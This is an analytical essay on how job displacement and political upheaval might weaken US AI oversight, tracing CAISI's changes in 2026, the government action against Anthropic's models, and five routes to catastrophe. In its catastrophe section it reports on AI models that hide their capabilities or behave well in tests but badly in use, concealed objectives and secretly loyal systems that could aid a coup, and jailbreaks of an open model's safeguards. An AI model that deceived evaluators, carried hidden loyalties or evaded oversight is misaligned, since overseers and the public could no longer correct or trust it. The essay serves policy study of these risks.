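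Some staff leave government for good. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis examined the careers of millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011 and found that senior career officials left more often at the start of a new presidency, especially in agencies whose views differed most from the president's. Spenkuch and colleagues found no such cycle in the civil service as a whole, so the losses seem to be concentrated near the top. In a more severe crisis, the remaining staff may not know whose orders to follow.

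*Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2022), by Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco, compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won. New parties replaced many head teachers and other school staff, and pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in schools that the mayor did not control. The effect is modest, but Brazil has plenty of people who can run a primary school. Staff turnover could do more harm to AI oversight, because few people anywhere know how to find out whether an AI model is hiding what it can do.

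A government in a divided country may struggle most with keeping its commitments. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the US government agencies created since 1946 had disappeared by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. If a company expects the next president to scrap a rule that requires a two-year safety programme, it may start the programme slowly or not at all.

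Most of these studies are about ordinary politics, such as elections, so they probably understate what a collapse of government would do. They don't establish that mass unemployment would cause any of these failures.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US body that tests AI models has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency best known for measurement, and companies submit their models to it voluntarily.

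In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. The centre kept testing models, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to promoting the industry, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). When the centre announced new testing agreements in May 2026, NIST (2026) said that developers often gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see the worst a model can do. The centre therefore continued to do the first job in the table after a change of president, name and stated purpose.

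CAISI's leadership was less stable. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director and lost the post after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened, which observers attributed partly to its hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In Axios's *Scoop* on the resignation, a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

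The centre's public reporting was affected next. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and codebreaking agency, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, is only consulted.

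A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The executive order itself does not call for a pause. The pause removed a way for outsiders to check the government's work, though there is a reasonable argument for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help someone do it. In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

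The centre continued to publish some work. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, appeared on 17 July. A joint report with Britain on another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed six days later. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes later draft guidance, but the model assessments listed since June are all of Chinese models. Americans can therefore read much less about the stronger models that American companies are building than about weaker foreign ones.

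By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. That month the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who did not want to be named. Critics fear that political staff could change or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case the centre would have a larger audience for less trustworthy results.

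Similar changes elsewhere make the critics' fear more plausible. Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the Commerce Department removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency had already replaced its independent research office with a unit inside the administrator's office. An agency official said that the administration's priorities now influence the research (Graham 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts who advised the government.

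The NSA's tests are even harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, though this would take more time. Without them, if the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model could escape the extra scrutiny and nobody outside the government would know why.

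### Money and staff

The centre has little money for this work. The Associated Press puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute receives. The publication Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from another federal fund, for a total of $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both funding comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

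The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 what the American centre would need to carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan. It also estimated the cost of a minimal version of the centre that would run basic tests but have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

| Annual budget | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| The centre's regular funding | 10 |
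| Regular funding plus the loan | 15 |
| Limit in a House bill that would give the centre a legal basis | 20 |
| Institute for Progress estimate for a minimal centre | 26 |
| The administration's request for 2027 | 27 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | 80–90 |
| Institute for Progress estimate for all the assigned work | 84 |
| US spending if it matched Britain's as a share of the government's budget | 850 |

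The institute puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the centre could employ only about 43 technical staff, even if it spent all $15 million on them and nothing on computing power. The administration's request for 2027 would nearly double the budget, but it was drawn up before the AI systems most capable of hacking appeared.

Transformer notes that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The documents may understate the American work, since they would probably omit the results of classified tests. Like CAISI, the British institute can't force companies to cooperate, but it has closer links to the rest of its government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

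CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new testing process, has lost much more than CAISI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that CISA has lost a third of its workforce under Trump and that the administration pushed out almost all its senior career officials. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's current term, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in software, to a limited group. CISA, which helps hospitals defend themselves against hackers, still had no access weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress.

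### Political choices in a calm economy

Officials made these changes as political decisions, for reasons that included dislike of regulation, a dispute with Anthropic, rivalry within the White House and concern about secrets. Unrest caused by AI did not produce them. American layoffs were low throughout 2026, and no protests forced the government to replace a director or stop a report. CAISI's history is therefore evidence that AI oversight is fragile, but not that job losses have begun to weaken it.

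If an administration can do this in a quiet year, it could presumably do it more easily during a national emergency, when fewer people would be paying attention. But CAISI can't block a model, and nobody has to follow its advice, so losing it would remove less protection than losing a powerful regulator. The greater harm from upheaval might be that Congress never builds a stronger body. A draft bill would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license the auditors who check AI companies, but Transformer reports that a dispute over limiting state AI laws has left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Congress would have even less time for it if it were also dealing with riots.

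### The action against Anthropic in June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed it could act very quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline for all users. The department needed no new law because it used its existing power over exports of sensitive technology. It allowed the models back on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, and in the meantime OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

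This case shows that a polarised country with weak institutions can still restrain AI companies. The United States was bitterly divided, its testing body was small and its cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff, yet a leading AI company withdrew its best products within days. Upheaval might even make such action easier, because a leader with emergency powers has fewer people to consult.

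It is less clear that the government can do this reliably. The Brennan Center says the department apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and David Sacks, who was no longer the White House's AI adviser. The same evidence might have led to a different decision if other people had been involved.

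Companies could not look up the rules, either. The administration reportedly finalised its framework for new models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual cases. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also criticises the approach, arguing that the supposedly voluntary order has in practice made approval compulsory for the most advanced models.

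Some critics doubt that safety was the motive. In February, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge called that label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action may have continued this feud, though allies of the administration deny it. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against this explanation, since OpenAI had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon. But that request came after the action against Anthropic, when singling out one company would have looked bad.

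The action was also poorly targeted if its purpose was to reduce cyberattacks. A model that finds software flaws can help hospitals fix them as well as criminals exploit them, and the withdrawal took it away from both. It may still have been right to stop access briefly while Anthropic closed a dangerous loophole. A government with good tests could have explained what the loophole was and when the company had fixed it.

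Officials with better judgement could protect the public more while interfering with fewer companies. Suppose companies release 20 advanced models and one of them is dangerous. If officials block four for reasons unrelated to the danger, they have a 20% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If they instead use a test that detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, they have a 90% chance of stopping it and would block about three models on average (0.9 + 1.9 = 2.8).

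Future enforcement may also face legal trouble. The June order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a licensing system unless it had a plausible basis in an existing law or Congress passed a new one. In June the government got around this by using its export-control power, which worked partly because Anthropic complied. In October Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, but that body has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and the next president could easily abolish it.

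The government could cut off access to Mythos and Fable because an American company ran them on computers it controlled. A Commerce Department order can't do the same to GLM-5.3, the successor to the Chinese model that CAISI assessed in July. Its developer, Z.ai, has published the weights, the file of numbers that anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model, and the government can't recall the copies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's September assessment also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable openly available model for cyber tasks.

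## How weakened oversight could lead to an AI catastrophe

Weakened oversight could lead to an AI catastrophe in at least five ways: a company could release a misaligned system, a leader could use AI to seize power, skilled people could misuse it, rival states could abandon agreements to restrain it, or governments and firms could gradually stop needing people. So far, no catastrophe has followed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki point out that evidence for one step in such a route doesn't support the other steps, so each step needs its own evidence.

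### A misaligned system that no outsider has checked

A misaligned system may behave well in tests but badly in use. The company that built it has a reason to interpret ambiguous test results generously, because a delay costs money and lets competitors catch up. If the system then runs in thousands of businesses and helps train its own successor, the company may struggle to undo a mistake.

Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

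Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's safety claims, as METR's reviews show. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. That reason will stop applying as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the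 public evidence suggested.

Other reviews found smaller problems. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and thought this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the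 company's leading indicators.

A second check helps only to the extent that it catches mistakes the first one missed. If a company's own tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an outside team catches 70% of those, only 6% of dangerous models get through. But a team that sees only what the company has written down may miss nearly all the same ones. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

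METR has had better access since then. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access much like an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still can't do a regulator's job, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with ties that close might have to turn down an audit.

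METR is a private organisation, so it could keep working through a government shutdown or even a coup. But if it found that a company was about to deploy a dangerous model, a government would have to stop the release, and upheaval could leave the government unable to do so. Upheaval could also weaken the pressure on companies to cooperate with evaluators. Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a White House dealing with riots may not notice if they break that promise.

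There is good evidence that outsiders find errors in developers' safety claims, but none yet that correcting those errors has averted a catastrophe, since in all three reviews METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

### A seizure of power with fewer accomplices

Someone who wants to seize a country illegally normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out orders, and enough other people to keep the trains and power stations running. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, about half of which failed.

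Many attempts to seize power fail because people refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, about 12 million workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed within five days. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens got in the soldiers' way, many soldiers held back, and within hours lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, it partly credited those citizens, along with soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

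Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking could let a few people seize power without the help of soldiers and officials. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him or her. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army then buys, and AI systems could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help design. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to gain power faster than anyone could respond. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

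Most of the barriers they propose are forms of oversight. Companies and governments would set rules against using AI to seize power, outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most capable models. The army would buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single company's systems controlled everything.

An experiment suggests that audits can work if auditors have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. All four teams knew there was something to find, but real auditors would not. A leader who had secretly trained a model to be loyal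 to them would also have a strong reason to deny auditors access.

Unrest could help a leader do that by supplying a pretext for emergency powers. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Part of that difference must come from the crises that led to the emergencies. Still, a president who can rule by decree can also dismiss inspectors, classify their findings or buy a policing system without asking the legislature.

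Riots also give a ruler a reason to want machines that can replace soldiers, who may refuse to fire on people from their own towns. The contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon in February would restrict this kind of use. It is uncomfortable to rely on a company's contract for this, because a government facing riots would push harder to remove the limits, and another supplier might agree to work without them.

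There is strong historical evidence that coups need many cooperating people, and reasonably good evidence that emergencies endanger democracies. Any claim about whether AI could replace the people a coup needs is a forecast, because no army in 2026 could hold a capital city without human soldiers.

### Skilled people with a grievance

Mass job displacement could leave many capable people angry and idle, and a few of them might use AI to attack others. Effective oversight makes such attacks harder. Companies test whether their models could help with weapons, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and watch for suspicious users, while police and intelligence agencies follow up on the warnings. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. A distracted government would be slower to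 investigate suspicious users and less likely to notice if a company stopped looking for them.

Studies have found little evidence that unemployment produces more terrorists. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková, in *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), compared 129 Hezbollah fighters killed in action with the Lebanese population. The fighters were slightly less likely to be poor (28% versus 33%) and more likely to have a secondary education (47% versus 38%). Eli Berman and colleagues, in *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), found that districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment had, if anything, fewer insurgent attacks on the government and its allies.

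But unemployment may change who joins terrorist groups. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor studied Palestinian suicide attackers in *Economic Conditions and the Quality of Suicide Terrorism* (2012). When economic conditions were bad, attackers tended to be older, better educated and more experienced, and the organisations sent them against more important targets, though bad conditions did not reliably lead to more attacks. Terrorist groups can apparently be more selective about recruits when good jobs are scarce.

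For AI misuse, this finding is more worrying than a rise in numbers would be, because one trained biologist may be more dangerous than many people without that training. Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog's *Engineers of Jihad* (2016) also suggests that career frustration can contribute to extremism among professionals. Engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists from Muslim countries where graduates struggled to find suitable work, but not among those from Saudi Arabia, where engineers had good prospects. They were also overrepresented among Islamists who grew up in the West, so thwarted careers can't be the whole explanation.

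Some of the most dangerous people had no trouble finding work. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, attracted chemists and doctors, many of whom joined during Japan's boom years. Despite their expertise, the cult failed in its attempts to make biological weapons. The FBI concluded that a scientist with a long career at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though some experts doubt this. The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home also had a job.

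Safeguards probably matter more than the number of angry people. Suppose ten skilled people a year attempt an attack that could cause mass death, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 1% a year. Twice as many attempts would raise it to about 2%. If weaker safeguards also made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, it would be nearly 10%. If AI can supply most of the expertise that attackers lack, trained biologists will have less of an advantage over people without that training, and safeguards will matter even more.

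### Agreements between rival states

American and Chinese regulators can't inspect AI laboratories in each other's countries. If the two governments wanted their companies to slow down or pass common tests, each would need some assurance that the other's companies were doing the same. Without it, each government may let its companies take fewer safety precautions for fear of falling behind.

After a summit with China in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China,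 in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this.

These are promises between leaders, with no published way to check them, so each side has reason to keep them only if it trusts the other to do the same. Suppose each government assigns a value of 3 to both sides holding back, 2 to racing while the other holds back, 1 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while the other races. Holding back is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to hold back too. Turmoil in Washington could end the arrangement by lowering China's estimate of the chance of American restraint from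 60% to 40%, even if neither leader wanted a race.

A change of leader is one reason for such doubts. Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009) that states were more likely to break military alliances after a new leader backed by different groups came to power, though the effect was weaker in democracies. Democracies can still be unreliable partners in calm times. In 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors reported that Iran was complying with it.

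An incident channel also needs someone with authority at each end. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters cut off Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev's telephones and took the equipment he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. For about three days, no foreign leader could have reached him for a decision.

However, domestic trouble can also make governments more cooperative. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Taylor Fravel, 2005) found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China tended to compromise when it faced threats at home, such as the 1959 revolt in Tibet, because it wanted its neighbours' help or at least quiet borders. A Chinese government worried about unemployed graduates might therefore welcome an AI agreement that let it slow automation without falling behind. The evidence doesn't clearly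 show whether upheaval would help or hurt on balance, and none of it concerns a technology that advances as quickly as AI.

### When governments and firms no longer need people

Kapp's coup collapsed partly because 12 million people stopped working. If machines had been doing their jobs, a strike would have changed very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Voting and other formal means of control may work less well once economies and governments no longer depend on people.

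Displacement would weaken that dependence in several ways:

- **Strikes.** A bus drivers' strike works because the buses stop. If software drives the buses, the drivers have nothing to withhold.
- **Taxes.** A government that lives on its citizens' earnings has a reason to keep them educated, healthy and willing to pay. One that lives on taxes from a few AI companies has less.
- **Military service and policing.** Rulers who need soldiers and police can't mistreat the families those people come from too badly. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would give them more freedom to do so, and could let them stop protests before they grew.

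Welfare payments would replace people's lost income but not their lost leverage. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state became the main distributor of wealth created by AI, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

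This could happen without anyone planning it and without riots. Companies could hand decisions to AI and governments could automate their armies because their rivals are doing so, and each decision would make sense to the people making it. Every AI system involved may do exactly what its owner asked, in which case the safety tests that METR and CAISI run would not detect a problem. Overseers would need to monitor something else, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

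In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone thinks that job displacement and threats to humanity's existence may be more closely related than they look. People had mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for suggesting to Sam Altman, at a 2023 hearing, that Altman's warning about such a threat might have referred to jobs. Whittlestone's concern is that if AI did almost all the work, people might have very little control over the resources they need to survive. This assumes that AI would do most cognitive work better than people, that employers would automate most valuable jobs, and that people would lose high-level control over the AI systems in the economy.

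*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path similar to Whittlestone's, from job displacement to a gradual loss of control, and its remedies include meeting people's economic needs. For Whittlestone that would not be enough, because a universal basic income gives people money but not power. Employment policy might therefore have to reserve some jobs for humans, for instance in politics or infrastructure, whether or not the people who hold them need the wages.

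Countries that live on oil are the best historical test of what happens when a government's money doesn't depend on its citizens' work. Michael Ross argues in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth has helped dictatorships survive, especially since about 1980. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), found no such effect. Norway was a well-established democracy before it struck oil and has remained one. Such money may therefore protect existing dictators without turning democracies into dictatorships.

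Retired people are another counterexample. Few of them work, strike or serve in the army, yet American politicians are famously afraid to cut their pensions because retired people vote. That is encouraging, but these voters live in a country whose soldiers, judges and tax officials are still human. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would protect the vote if AI did those jobs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. People who saw this happening might well interrupt that progress through elections, strikes or riots. A temporary loss of influence is also not yet a catastrophe. As the Sienickis point out, delegating decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to take those decisions back.

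### How much each route depends on instability

One way to compare the routes is to estimate how much of each danger would disappear if politics stayed calm. Ord uses the same subtraction to measure a risk factor. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the ranking below is a judgement.

| Rank | Route | Dependence on instability | What could still cause it in calm times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI-enabled seizure of power | High | A company leader with secretly loyal systems, or an elected leader who weakens the courts step by step |
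| 2 | Collapse of agreements between states | Moderate | Mutual suspicion, or an ordinary change of president |
| 3 | Release of a misaligned system | Low to moderate | Competition between companies, and checks that are voluntary anyway |
| 4 | Misuse by skilled people | Low | Attackers with secure jobs, and capable models that anyone can download |
| 5 | Gradual disempowerment | None | Routine decisions by firms and governments to automate |

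Misaligned systems would rank higher among these risks if Congress created a regulator that could block a release, because safety would then depend more on that regulator continuing to function during a crisis.

A high rank doesn't mean a large risk. Gradual disempowerment may be the most or the least likely of the five, and political calm would not be evidence either way. Ten million displaced workers living quietly on generous pensions would give no leader a pretext for emergency powers, but they could not strike if the pensions stopped.

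## When upheaval has led to stronger institutions

Unrest has often forced governments to reform. Job losses from AI could therefore lower the chance of a catastrophe if they led to strikes, riots or voter anger that made governments supervise AI companies more strictly.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) why frightened rulers may create a lasting institution when a handout would be cheaper. If rulers promise a crowd lower bread prices, the crowd knows they can break the promise once it has gone home. The right to vote is much harder to take back. Similarly, an AI company's voluntary promise may last only as long as the public anger that prompted it, while a law is likely to last longer.

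### The Reform Act of 1832

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tested this theory on the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed threshing machines. At the time, at most 3% of English people could vote, and most of the growing industrial cities had no members of Parliament. The Whigs wanted to give those cities seats and let more property owners vote, while the Tories opposed any reform. In March 1831 a reform bill passed the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. The Whig prime minister, Earl Grey, then called an election that became a referendum on the bill.

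Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of seats won by pro-reform candidates by 0.47 percentage points. By their lowest estimate, the riots alone would have raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%. The share actually rose to 56.6% in 1831, so the riots would account for nearly two-fifths of the increase, although Aidt and Franck say about half.

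Two findings suggest that the areas that rioted were not already moving towards reform. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which came before most of them, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away made no difference. Because the unrest spread along the roads from a village in Kent, Aidt and Franck used walking time from that village to separate the effect of the riots from that of local politics. Estimates from this and a second method were two to five times as large as the lowest estimate.

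The riots seem to have influenced voters more than politicians. A later study of the one-vote victory by the same two economists, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), found that peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important role. Violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but rural violence had none. The riots helped the Whigs, whose leaders had favoured limited reform long before the unrest began.

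The rioters gained very little. The act roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but farm labourers still could not vote. Both parties supported putting down the riots by force, and the courts hanged 19 people and sent nearly 500 to Australia. In 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher. Protests about machines and wages helped pass a law about elections, so anger about AI and jobs may also lead to laws on other subjects.

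Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to democratic reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But in these cases, rulers shared power with people who had none. Most countries with leading AI companies, apart from China, are already democracies, but they lack a capable regulator.

### The New Deal and the fall of the Weimar Republic

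The New Deal, the programme of reforms that President Franklin Roosevelt began in 1933, created capable regulators. By then, about a quarter of American workers were unemployed and some 9,000 banks had failed in four years. That April, farmers in Iowa dragged a judge from his courtroom and put a noose around his neck because he would not promise to stop foreclosing on farms.

By 1935 Congress had created federal insurance for bank deposits, a board to protect trade unions, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. Only nine insured banks failed in 1934. AI oversight would need a power like the SEC's, which required companies selling shares to the public to give it information they had previously kept private. A Senate investigation had helped make this possible by questioning leading bankers in public. People were already angry at Wall Street, and the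 hearings produced evidence of particular practices that a law could forbid.

But Congress created the SEC in June 1934, nearly five years after the stock market crash. If the critical period for AI lasts only a few years, an equally good regulator could come too late.

In Germany, the same depression ended in dictatorship. The German civil service was probably more professional than the American one, so a shortage of competent officials does not explain the difference. Sweden is a useful third case because its democracy was also young.

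| | United States | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment at its worst | About a quarter of workers | About 30% of workers | Nearly a quarter of union members |
| Age of the democracy | Constitution in force since 1789 | Constitution in force since 1919 | First election with votes for women in 1921 |
| Majority in parliament | Democrats held 313 of 435 House seats from 1933 | Nazis and Communists held 319 of 608 seats from July 1932 | Social Democrats made a deal with the farmers' party in 1933 |
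| Main response to the slump | Relief payments, public works and new regulators | Spending cuts and tax rises until mid-1932 | Public works and support for farm prices |
| Outcome | Democracy survived | Dictatorship in 1933 | Democracy survived |

Germany's last government with a majority in parliament fell in March 1930, after its parties could not agree on how to pay for unemployment insurance. The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, cut spending and raised taxes by presidential decree. Parliament passed 98 laws in 1930 and five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66. Germans had grown used to being governed without parliament before Hitler abolished what remained of parliamentary government.

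Austerity probably helped the Nazis. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (2021), by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues, finds that the party did better in areas where spending cuts and tax rises were larger. Gary King and colleagues report in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (2008) that the Nazis gained most among people who still had work but had become poorer, such as shopkeepers and small farmers, while people who lost their jobs tended to turn to the Communists. During the AI transition, people who fear for their jobs or have taken a pay cut may therefore matter as much politically as people who have been laid off.

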